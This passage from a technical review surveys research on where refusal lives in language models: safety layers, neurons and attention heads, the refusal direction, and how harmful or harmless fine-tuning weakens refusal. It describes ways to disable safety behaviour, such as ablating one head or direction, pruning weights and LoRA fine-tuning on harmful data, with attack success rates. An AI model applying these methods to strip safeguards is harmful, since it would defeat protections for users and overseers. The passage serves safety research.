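Other researchers have looked for parts larger than single weights. Shen Li and three co-authors proposed a run of consecutive middle layers, which they called safety layers. Their method, SafeLayer, has two stages (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*). The first stage compares the model's internal vectors for pairs of requests. In the early layers, the vectors for a harmless and a harmful request are about as similar as those for two harmless requests. A gap between the two similarities appears in the middle layers and later levels off.

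The second stage tries to find where the safety layers end. It scales all the weights in a candidate range of layers up or down, then counts how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process?" If adding a layer to the range strengthens the effect of scaling on refusals, that layer counts as a safety layer.

The first stage replicates well. Li and colleagues found the same gap in four models with ten sets of harmful requests, and *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) also reports it. But the gap, like a successful probe, doesn't prove that refusal depends on those layers. The second stage was meant to prove this, but Li and colleagues could not reproduce it. In Llama 2 the peaks fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, depending on the test set, and one of the other models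 often had no clear endpoint.

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for safety neurons, using "neuron" in its usual sense of an MLP unit. They trained three models to follow instructions, then used DPO to make a safer version of each. They ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed between the two versions while answering. To test the top 20,000, they copied those neurons' activations from the safer version into the version without DPO at every token.

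Those neurons were between 3% and 6% of the total, and copying them recovered over 90% of the gain in safety, as scored by a separate model. Copying the same number of random neurons from each layer had no effect. Five training runs with different random seeds produced nearly the same list. However, the DPO training could only rescale activations in the MLP blocks, so the search was bound to find the changes there. It is unknown whether ordinary safety training would give the same list.

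In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) took each harmful request to Llama-2-7B-chat and found the attention head whose removal most changed the next-token probabilities. Disabling that one head, about 0.006% of the parameters, raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64%. Most of the model's 1,024 heads hardly mattered, and the most important was head 26 in layer 2.

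The result depended heavily on how Zhou and colleagues disabled attention heads and how they chose them. They disabled a head either by making it spread its attention evenly over all the earlier tokens or by shrinking its output to almost nothing. When they chose between one and five heads for their effect on a whole set of harmful requests, evening out the attention raised the success rate across two datasets by 58 to 72 percentage points, while shrinking the output raised it by at most three. The gap was smaller when they chose heads separately for each request, with increases of 28 to 66 points from evening out the attention and 3 to 45 from shrinking the output. The two methods also produced top-ten lists of heads with little in common.

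Zhou and colleagues conclude that the important heads extract information about harm, and suggest that other parts of the model can make up for a silenced head. But at least for the heads chosen across a whole set of requests, a head with evenly spread attention may still write an average of the request into the residual stream, and this misleading signal may disrupt refusal. Silencing the head would then weaken refusal even if refusal didn't need the head's normal output.

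### Do these methods find the same parts?

| Study | Part | Where in Llama-2-7B | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | single weights | throughout, more separable in MLP blocks | set weights to zero |
| Karamat and Chamon | single weights | mainly MLP output matrices | set weights to zero |
| SafeLayer | whole layers | consecutive middle layers | scale weights up or down |
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | top examples mostly in layers 26 to 30 | copy in activations from a safer model |
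| Zhou and colleagues | attention heads | chiefly head 26 in layer 2 | even out attention |

The studies found that refusal depends on different parts of the model: an attention head near the bottom, a group of MLP neurons near the top, and the middle layers. These results could still be compatible if refusal happens in steps. An early head might gather the relevant words, the middle layers might separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and late neurons might shape the answer. Breaking any step would then break refusal, just as setting either a or b to zero did in the toy model. None of the studies tested whether the parts they found work together in this way.

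The studies also measured different things. Zhou and colleagues counted nonsensical answers as failed attacks, whereas Wei and colleagues' pattern match would count them as successes. Chen and colleagues didn't count refusals, so some of the neurons they identified may affect how safe an answer is without making the model refuse.

### The region moves with the examples

If refusal depends on one fixed set of weights, a search using any reasonable collection of harmful requests should find that set. Li and colleagues tested this by running several search methods on ten collections each. For each method, they divided the number of weights or neurons that appeared in all ten resulting regions by the number that appeared in at least one, so identical regions would score 1.

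Regions found with SNIP had overlap scores between 0.28 and 0.46 across four chat models, including Qwen2.5-7B, and those found with Wanda scored between 0.55 and 0.72. Two random sets of 1% of the weights would score only about 0.005. But some of the overlap has little to do with refusal, because both methods multiply by the size of the weight, so large weights tend to rank highly on any text. After Li and colleagues removed the top utility weights, the remaining weights, which are supposed to be specific to safety, were the least stable, scoring between 0.15 and 0.26 with SNIP and between 0.25 and 0.37 with Wanda.

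When each collection covered a single type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, collections with more similar requests produced SNIP or Wanda regions that overlapped more, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. The search may therefore be identifying weights that handle particular subjects as well as weights that produce refusals.

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, report better agreement. They first exaggerated the effect of safety training on a Llama-3-8B model, then found that different search methods picked out very similar weights. But this was agreement between methods, whereas Li and colleagues compared collections of requests. When Li and colleagues ran Yi and colleagues' method on ten collections, it scored 0.39 on Llama-3-8B and only 0.01 on a Mistral model. Several methods can agree on one set of examples and still all pick out different weights when the examples change.

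Li and colleagues didn't remove the regions they found, so it is still possible that removing any one of several quite different regions would end refusal. Refusal would then depend on each of them, and no single region could be called the only safety-critical one.

### From "removal breaks it" to "it is stored here"

If a model stops refusing when a part of it is removed, this shows at most that the part was necessary for refusal in that model, on the requests tested. It doesn't show that the part is sufficient to produce refusal, or that it is specific to refusal.

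Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that the weights they identified are not sufficient on their own, because the model collapses when all its other weights are set to zero. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing sufficiency by copying activations into a less safe model, which made it safer. But the rest of that model was still running, and the copied activations carried the results of everything the safer model had computed up to that point.

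It is harder to show that refusal depends on specific weights, because removing weights without targeting safety can also weaken it. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) studied models that had been made smaller by removing whole layers, without targeting safety. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe requests before the removal and 29% to 51% after it. Wei and colleagues found that removing a random 10% of the weights weakened refusal and lowered accuracy to below 0.5. A convincing test therefore has to show that the chosen weights matter more to refusal than a similar number of other weights of similar size, and that the model keeps its other abilities.

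Even parts that pass such a test may have other functions. Chen and colleagues repeated their search on models trained for helpfulness and found many of the same neurons. When they replaced the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons in the safer models with those from the helpful models, the answers became more helpful and less safe. The same neurons served both purposes with different activations, so the term "safety neurons" describes only part of what they do.

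Orgad and colleagues provide the best controls, along with evidence from newer models. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and the OLMo 3 family from 2025. They mainly targeted the ability to write harmful answers once refusal has been bypassed. They kept the sign of the SNIP score, so they removed only weights that supported this behaviour. Removing about 0.001% of the weights or less greatly reduced harmful answers. Removing the next-ranked weights or random weights of matching size did not have the same effect.

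After the weights that supported writing harmful answers were removed, the models could still refuse harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Removing the weights that supported refusal also left the models able to write harmful answers, so the two abilities depend on largely separate weights. Orgad and colleagues also traced refusal to a short run of consecutive layers, which partly supports the idea behind safety layers, although SafeLayer's procedure did not replicate.

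Redundancy causes the opposite problem, because removal tests can miss parts that matter. Suppose two paths each push a model one point towards refusal, and the model needs only half a point to refuse. If either path is removed, the model still refuses, so a search that tests one part at a time would miss both. This could be why Zhou and colleagues saw so little effect when they shrank the output of a few attention heads chosen for a whole set of requests.

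Refusal may also depend on parts of the model that existed before safety training. Zhou and colleagues replaced all the attention weights in a chat model with those of its base model, and the hybrid was nearly as safe as the chat model. Evening out the attention of one head ended most refusals. Refusal therefore depended heavily on what that head did, but mostly did not require the changes that training had made to the attention weights. The head resembles the weight a in the toy model, which refusal depended on even though safety training never changed it.

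Removing the weights that an ability depends on doesn't necessarily erase the ability. Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights that models needed for harmful writing, then fine-tuned the pruned models on harmful examples. The ability largely returned, although some answers had the form of harmful content without usable substance. Much of the knowledge behind the answers was therefore outside the removed weights. Researchers haven't run the same test on refusal as thoroughly. But Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning could usually still remove refusal when they froze the top safety weights, so later training can remove refusal without changing some of the weights it depends on.

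## The refusal direction, and what later fine-tuning does to it

Researchers have used pruning to look for refusal in a model's weights, but it appears to take a much simpler form in the activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that one direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model refuses. They tested thirteen open models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

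### Finding and testing the direction

Arditi and colleagues calculated the refusal direction from each model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

A chat model receives each request inside a template whose last few tokens mark where the request ends and the answer should begin. The researchers calculated r at each of these tokens in every layer and tested the candidates on separate prompts. They kept the one that best induced refusal when added and suppressed it when removed, while otherwise changing the model little.

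The addition test adds r to the activations at one layer, so x′ = x + r. The removal test deletes whatever part of each activation lies along r, in every layer. If r̂ is r rescaled to length one, removal gives

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the averages are (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference between the averages is r = (4, 0). Adding r to a harmless request's activation of (1, 3) gives (5, 3), which resembles a harmful request's activation. Removing the component along r from a harmful request's activation of (5.5, 3) leaves (0, 3). Removal sets the first number to zero, but the harmless average is 1, so removal changes the activations of harmless requests too, and the researchers also had to check for side effects.

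Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of a hundred harmful requests. Removing r made them answer most of these, while adding r made them refuse ordinary requests. With r added, Gemma 7B responded to a request for three benefits of yoga by saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but one of their results complicates this. They permanently removed the direction by editing the weights, then tested the models on 159 other harmful requests. The attack success rate for Qwen 7B was about the same with its default system prompt (79.2%) as without it (74.8%). For Llama-2 7B, it was only 22.6% with the system prompt but 79.9% without it. Something other than this direction could apparently still keep Llama-2 from complying.

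### One direction or several?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They optimised a direction to pass the addition and removal tests while leaving the answers to harmless requests unchanged. This direction was more precise than the difference in means. Removing it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on a truthfulness test from 61.1 to 56.7, while removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the score to 52.8. The difference in means therefore seems to include some things that have little to do with refusal.

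They also found cones of directions that control refusal. Each cone is built from up to five directions at right angles to one another, and any combination of those directions with non-negative coefficients also controls refusal.

Finding several refusal directions at right angles to each other is weak evidence that the model has that many refusal mechanisms, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

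Two directions can also be far apart in angle and still induce refusal through the same component. Suppose refusal depends only on the first of two numbers, so that the true direction is (1, 0). The direction (0.2, 0.98) is 78 degrees away from it. Adding five times that direction raises the first number by 1, so it induces refusal just as well as adding (1, 0) once.

Even directions at right angles can belong to one mechanism. For example, an early layer might write direction u when a request is harmful, and a later layer might read u and write direction v, which produces the refusal. Removing either direction would end refusal, even though they are two steps in the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the amount of the other unchanged throughout the layers. They found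 several refusal directions that passed, which is better evidence for several mechanisms than the angles alone.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including those over safety, lack of ability and vague requests. The directions differ geometrically and fall into sensible groups, yet adding any of them has much the same effect on behaviour. The model refuses more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The proposed explanation is that the directions share a core, and each also has features specific to its kind of refusal, which mainly affect style. Removal tests suggest that the core doesn't account for all refusal, because several refusal components remain.

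*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the idea of a single refusal direction. It covers four sizes of Qwen3, a family of models that reason at length before answering, and one older model that does not. Winninger fitted a nonlinear classifier to the activations and took the directions along which its output changed fastest. The table gives the attack success rate after removing one or more directions. The "difference in means" column uses the method of Arditi and colleagues, and the last three columns use Winninger's.

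| Model | Original | Difference in means | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

One direction was clearly not enough for the 8B and 14B models. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on either model, so general damage from removing directions doesn't explain the 8B result.

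It is less clear that the extra directions are refusal directions in the full sense. When Winninger added them to Qwen3 8B's activations, the second induced some refusals but soon made the model produce nonsense, and the third, fourth and fifth did little or nothing. The number of directions also depends on the search method, since removing five directions found by the method of Wollschläger and colleagues gave a success rate of only 34% on the same model. In the 14B model, removing five of Winninger's directions still left most refusals in place, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell for reasons Winninger couldn't explain.

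Lee and colleagues have since reproduced the original result on other models. Removing a single refusal direction cut refusal rates from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction changed nothing. Removing the refusal direction in the final layer alone also ended refusal.

Model size probably doesn't fully explain Winninger's result, because Arditi and colleagues had found a single direction in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. A more likely reason is that Qwen3 reasons before it answers. Winninger took the directions from the end of the prompt, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens after that point before it refuses. Winninger also counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained harmful information, while Lee and colleagues looked for refusal phrases. In many chat models, one direction is enough to switch off most refusals, but other directions may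 also contribute to refusal.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Because r comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, it could represent the request's harmfulness, the model's tendency to refuse, or a mixture. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes how Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the two by taking a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the template tokens after it. Their interventions showed that the two directions have separate effects. Some prompts designed to defeat refusal suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place.

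The request's last token and the template's last token are only a few tokens apart, but the model has just processed the whole request at the first and computes the first word of the answer at the second. If fine-tuning weakens refusal, a researcher can check both positions to see whether the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or still does but refuses less often.

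### After harmless fine-tuning

Cao and colleagues made this comparison with their 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They trained on five harmless datasets, mostly with low-rank updates, and also fine-tuned two of the models in full. Refusal usually weakened after training on general instructions or code. Among the low-rank versions of seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 cases, Dolly in 18, and a set of coding instructions in 15. Mathematics and medical questions almost never weakened it, though mathematics problems did in OLMo-2-13B. Repeating a run with another random seed could change harmful compliance by up to 26 percentage points.

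Cao and colleagues used frozen probes at both positions and measured how well each one separated harmful from harmless requests:

separation = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / spread of scores within the groups

They then divided the separation in the fine-tuned model by the separation in the original. A result of 1 means the original probe works as well as before.

At the request's last token, this figure was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the template's last token, the median was 0.87 where refusal held and only 0.38 where it weakened. A selection of the models shows how consistent the difference was:

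| Model | Harmful compliance, original | Harmful compliance, where refusal weakened | Separation left at template's last token, where refusal weakened | Separation left there, where refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.27–0.34 | 0.89–1.02 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 0.44–0.49 | 0.69–0.96 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% | 0.33–0.37 | 0.42–0.94 |
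| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% | 0.20–0.45 | 0.46–0.93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.57–0.76 | 0.88–0.99 |

In each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusal kept less separation than every version that still refused. Across all 138 versions, the rise in harmful compliance had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the separation left at the template's last token, but only 0.16 with the separation left at the request's last token. No single cutoff works for all the models, though. Refusal was weakened in Qwen3-32B at a separation of 0.57, while some versions of Gemma-3-12B kept less than that and still refused.

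The separation shrank because harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests stayed where they were. Where refusal weakened, the gap between the two groups' average scores fell to a median of 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives about 0.41, close to the measured 0.38. Harmful requests still nearly always scored higher than harmless ones. But with the original cutoff, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this position, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

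The same pattern appeared along the directions from earlier work. Along the difference in means at the template's last token, which is essentially the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, the median separation fell to 0.43 of its original value where refusal weakened and 0.88 where it held. Along the corresponding direction at the request's last token, the figure was 1.01 in both groups. In the toy model, this looks more like a fall in b than a rise in t, because raising t would have left both internal signals unchanged.

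Fine-tuning should cause some change at the template's last token, because it trains the model to write different answers and the model computes the first word of each answer there. To check for this, Cao and colleagues also fitted a control probe that detected whether a request was longer than usual. This probe kept 0.99 of its separation at the end of the request. At the template's last token, it kept 0.72 where refusal held and 0.58 where refusal weakened. So fine-tuning disturbs this position in general, and somewhat more when refusal weakens. But the harmfulness probe tracked refusal far more closely, separating the weakened versions from the others in all eight models, while the length probe did so in only two.

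Where refusal weakened, training a new probe on each fine-tuned model raised the median at the template's last token from 0.38 to 0.67. Part of the original loss therefore occurred because fine-tuning had rearranged information that a new linear probe could still recover, and the rest was a loss of separation that it couldn't.

The shift also helped predict which harmful requests a model would answer. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the median score at the template's last token was 0.39 for harmful requests the fine-tuned models answered and 0.62 for those they still refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones still scored 0.95. The original model's scores did not predict well which requests the fine-tuned models would answer, so most of these requests were not borderline before fine-tuning.

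There were exceptions. After training on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B's score for a request about scraping email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. Its score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined.

The internal change came early in training. An eighth of the way through the runs that ended with weakened refusal, the median separation at the template's last token had fallen to 0.50, close to its final value of 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points. This is consistent with the internal change causing the loss of refusal, but a common cause could also produce both at different speeds.

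The near-perfect results at the request's last token depend partly on the test data. Cao and colleagues took the harmful and harmless requests from different collections, so the two sets differ in wording and style as well as harmfulness. On requests from new sources, the median separation in model versions with weakened refusal was 0.84 at the request's last token and 0.46 at the template's last token. Separation was still higher at the request's last token, but the claim that the signal there is completely intact holds only for familiar kinds of requests.

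The new sources also helped show what each position represents. At the template's last token, the original probes flagged 97% to 99% of the new harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. Models often refuse these harmless requests too, so the probes at this position seem to detect a tendency to refuse. At the request's last token, the probes flagged only 1% to 6% of the harmless requests, but also only 27% to 51% of the harmful ones.

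### After harmful fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues used frozen probes on the six models they had fine-tuned on a hundred harmful examples each. They read the last token of the input at four depths, with three training runs per model, for a total of 72 measurements. They took both harmful and harmless prompts from a single dataset to reduce differences in wording. Those differences matter because a classifier that only counts words can separate AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly. Cao and colleagues drew heavily on AdvBench for their harmful requests and took some of their harmless ones from Alpaca.

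After the attack, the probes could still rank prompts by harmfulness. The chance that a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one was between 75.0% and 99.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. In 67 of the 72 measurements, the probes did better than the word-counting classifier, which scored about 84% on these prompts.

The original cutoff worked much less well, with accuracy between 50% and 95%, and no higher than 60% in 49 of the 72 measurements. A cutoff can fail even when the ranking is still correct. For example, suppose that harmful prompts originally score 8 and 9, harmless prompts score 1 and 2, and the cutoff is 5. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 5, the harmful prompts score 3 and 4 and the harmless ones −4 and −3. The ranking is still perfect, but every prompt is now below the cutoff.

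Moving the cutoff partly fixes this. Lee and colleagues reset it for Llama-3.1-8B using only harmless prompts, then tested it on new prompts. Average accuracy, with harmful and harmless prompts weighted equally, rose from 60.2% to 71.3%. The new cutoff improves the detector but doesn't make the model refuse again.

Lee and colleagues also fitted new probes to three base models, which had never had safety training. These probes ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 90.7% to 94.4% of the time, compared with 94.6% to 97.6% for the safety-trained versions of the same models. Most of the ability to separate these prompts therefore comes from pretraining. If a probe still works after fine-tuning, it may be relying mostly on the base model's general knowledge of language and the world.

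### What a working probe does and does not show

A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can read the information from the activations, but not that the model uses that information to decide whether to refuse. In a control test, Cao and colleagues' probes could also read a request's length at the template's last token, although nobody has suggested that models refuse requests because of their length. The results for the attention-head classifiers in the pruning experiments give a similar reason for caution.

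The frozen probes' success at the end of the request is evidence against the explanation that harmless fine-tuning erases the difference between harmful and harmless requests, at least for familiar kinds of requests. The result fits Guo and colleagues' account, in which fine-tuning mainly damages the link between recognising harm and refusing, but it doesn't establish that account. The model might use another signal for harm that these probes don't read, and fine-tuning could have damaged that signal.

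The change at the template's last token is a plausible cause of weaker refusal, but Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about it. Testing whether it is the cause requires changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change.

### Putting the direction back

Lee and colleagues found that restoring the refusal direction only partly brought back the refusal lost to harmful fine-tuning. They added the original model's refusal direction to the activations of the fine-tuned models, varying the layers and the strength. The best result on Llama-3.1-8B was a refusal rate of 0.37, compared with 0.92 before the fine-tuning. Copying in the original model's whole internal state at a suitable layer restored refusal almost completely, so what was missing lay largely outside the refusal direction.

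On Qwen2.5-14B, the same method restored refusal of harmful prompts to 98%, close to the original model's 99%. But the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, while the original had refused none. Adding a fixed vector pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt, so it can restore refusals without making them selective.

Lee and colleagues then let the amount restored vary from prompt to prompt. They calculated the difference between the original and damaged models' activations on each prompt, found the strongest single direction in those differences, and restored only the part of each difference along that direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, this had between 0% and 39% of the effect of copying the whole state, depending on the run and layer. On OLMo-2-13B, it had 89% of the effect at one layer and the full effect at another. Harmful fine-tuning may therefore remove something close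 to a single direction in some models and something spread over many directions in others.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one direction from an intact model can end refusal, but restoring that direction in a damaged model mostly doesn't bring refusal back. Similarly, cutting any one of the wires a circuit needs will stop it, but replacing one wire won't fix it if several are damaged.

### How the direction drifts over several tasks

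Fine-tuning can also change which direction best separates harmful from harmless requests. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three ordinary tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. After each task, they recalculated the refusal direction, compared it with the original, and tested whether removing the new direction still suppressed refusal.

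The researchers compared training on the tasks alone with two methods of preserving safety, both of which mixed in the same small set of harmful and harmless requests. The first method trained the model on supplied answers that refused the harmful requests and helped with the harmless ones. The second trained it to match the original model's output scores on those answers. The table gives averages over three task orders. Its last column shows the share of refusals that disappeared when the researchers removed the model's current refusal direction.

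| Model | Training | Cosine similarity to original direction | Attack success rate | Refusals lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | 1.000 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | −29% |
| Mistral-7B | tasks and supplied answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | tasks and matching the original | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
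| Llama-3-8B | tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | tasks and supplied answers | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | tasks and matching the original | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |

The negative figure means that the model refused more often after the direction was removed, although it had refused only 15% of harmful requests before. The figures for the untouched models are also lower than the near-total loss of refusal that Arditi and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fixed the layer in advance instead of searching for the most effective direction. They also used harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, which changes the difference in means.

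The refusal direction rotated furthest in the models that became safest and almost as far in those that became least safe, so rotation alone is a poor indicator of whether refusal has weakened. The length of the difference in means was no better. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 2.89 to 2.08 after training on the tasks alone, when refusal weakened, and from 2.89 to 2.44 after training with supplied answers, when refusal became almost universal. The fall to 2.44 may have happened because the model also refused more harmless requests, which would bring the two means closer together. Its refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that look suspicious rose from 13.0% to 66.4%.

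In Llama-3-8B, training with supplied answers also changed what refusal depended on. The trained model refused nearly every harmful request, and removing its current refusal direction eliminated about 6% of those refusals, compared with 69% in the original model. Further training can therefore leave a model that refuses at least as reliably as before but relies much less on the direction that used to control refusal.

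## Whether removing refusal moves the same weights

If later fine-tuning removed refusal by undoing safety training, its update would point in the opposite direction to the safety update and change mostly the same weights. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed refusal from a large model by training only a low-rank update. Their result shows that a low-rank update is enough to remove refusal, but not that low rank makes refusal easy to remove, since people also use LoRA to teach models ordinary skills.

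### Comparing the updates in five models

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, compared weight updates directly in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. For each model, they computed the alignment update by subtracting the base model's weights from the released chat model's. They then fine-tuned the chat model on 20,000 maths problems to get a useful update, and separately on 4,000 harmful questions with compliant answers to get a harmful update.

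The alignment update covers all of the developer's post-training, so Ponkshe and colleagues also trained their own safety-tuned versions of the base models, using only answers labeled safe in the public dataset BeaverTails. They repeated the comparisons with these models.

Their first two experiments split an update into two parts. Like Wei and colleagues in their pruning study, they built a projection P = UUᵀ, this time from the alignment update's k strongest output patterns. Any later update Δ then splits into

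Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ

The first part writes only along the alignment update's top patterns, and the second writes only at right angles to them. The researchers added each part separately to the chat model and tested the result. As controls, they used k randomly chosen patterns from the alignment update and k patterns from a random matrix.

They also measured how much of an update's squared size, or energy, the projection kept:

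energy kept = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

The amount of the harmful update's energy that the patterns kept rose linearly with k, at about the same rate for the top patterns and both controls. The maths update behaved the same way. So the harmful update did not run mainly through the directions that alignment had changed most. If it had, the top patterns would have kept much more of its energy than random patterns.

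The top patterns had a larger effect on behaviour. The table shows the results with half of the patterns. Harm is the average score, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave to answers to harmful requests, and maths is the share of school problems solved. "Random half" uses patterns from a random matrix.

| Model | Harm: chat model | Full harmful update | Top half | Random half | Maths: chat model | Full maths update | Top half | Random half |
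|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

In every model, the top half of the directions made the harmful update more harmful and the maths update more useful than a random half did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general and are not specific to safety.

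The alignment update's strongest directions may matter somewhat more for refusal than for maths, though. In Llama 2 7B, the top half produced 52% of the full rise in harm, compared with 25% for the random half. For maths, the figures were 60% and 50%. Across the five models, the top half's share exceeded the random half's by 13 to 33 percentage points for harm and by 9 to 14 for maths. However, the maths differences are only 0.01 to 0.03 before accounting for rounding error, and a harm score is hard to compare with a test score.

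The second experiment used a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. Removing the alignment update's top patterns from the new update reduced both harm and maths ability. Compared with removing random patterns, it reduced maths ability more and harm at about the same rate. If the harm came through the top patterns, removing them should have made the model safer with little loss of maths ability.

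Running both experiments on one layer at a time, in ten layers of one Qwen model, did not reveal a layer where the two could be separated. The results were also similar for a small Llama model that Ponkshe and colleagues had trained for safety with DPO.

### How to measure overlap

Refusal might still depend on directions that are not among the alignment update's strongest. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates with each other, using a measure called Mode Subspace Overlap, or MSO. For each update, they kept the smallest number of output patterns that together held a chosen share of its energy. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the k₁ and k₂ patterns kept for two updates, then

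MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between every pattern in one set and every pattern in the other. The fraction is 0 if the two sets are at right angles, and 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the space spanned by the larger.

Suppose e₁, e₂ and e₃ are directions at right angles to each other. One update uses the plane of e₁ and e₂, and the other uses the plane of e₁ and e₃. The only nonzero cosine is between e₁ and itself, so the sum is 1, and dividing by 2 gives an overlap of 0.5.

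Whether 0.5 is a lot depends on the number of dimensions. A random direction in d dimensions has, on average, k/d of its squared length inside any given k-dimensional space. Adding this up over all the directions in one set and dividing by the size of the smaller set gives the overlap expected by chance:

chance MSO = max(k₁, k₂) / d

Two random planes in four dimensions have an average overlap of 2/4, so an overlap of 0.5 is no evidence that two planes are related. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical width for a model of this size, the average for random planes is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, so an overlap of 0.5 is about 1,000 times the chance level.

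MSO has some blind spots. It ignores sign, so an update and its exact reverse have an overlap of 1. It also looks only at what an update writes, and not at which inputs trigger it. Consider these two changes to a 2-by-2 matrix:

```
Change A     Change B
  1 0          0 1
  0 0          0 0
```

Matrices A and B both write to the first output, so their MSO is 1. But A responds only to the first input and B only to the second. They have no changed entries in common, so their cosine similarity is 0 when each matrix is treated as one long vector.

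### Which updates overlap most

Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. In the released chat models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. The alignment and harmful updates were not the pair with the most overlap in any layer of the five models. In the safety-tuned models, the useful and safety updates overlapped most, and much more than the harmful and safety updates did.

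We would expect the opposite if safety training and its reversal shared a special set of directions. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that the updates instead share a general "learning subspace" that training uses for any task.

Differences in how the updates were made could explain part of the result for the chat models. The same researchers made the useful and harmful updates from the same starting weights with similar settings, while the developer made the alignment update starting from the base model. But this can't explain the result for the safety-tuned models, where the useful and harmful updates also shared a starting point, yet the useful and safety updates were closer to each other.

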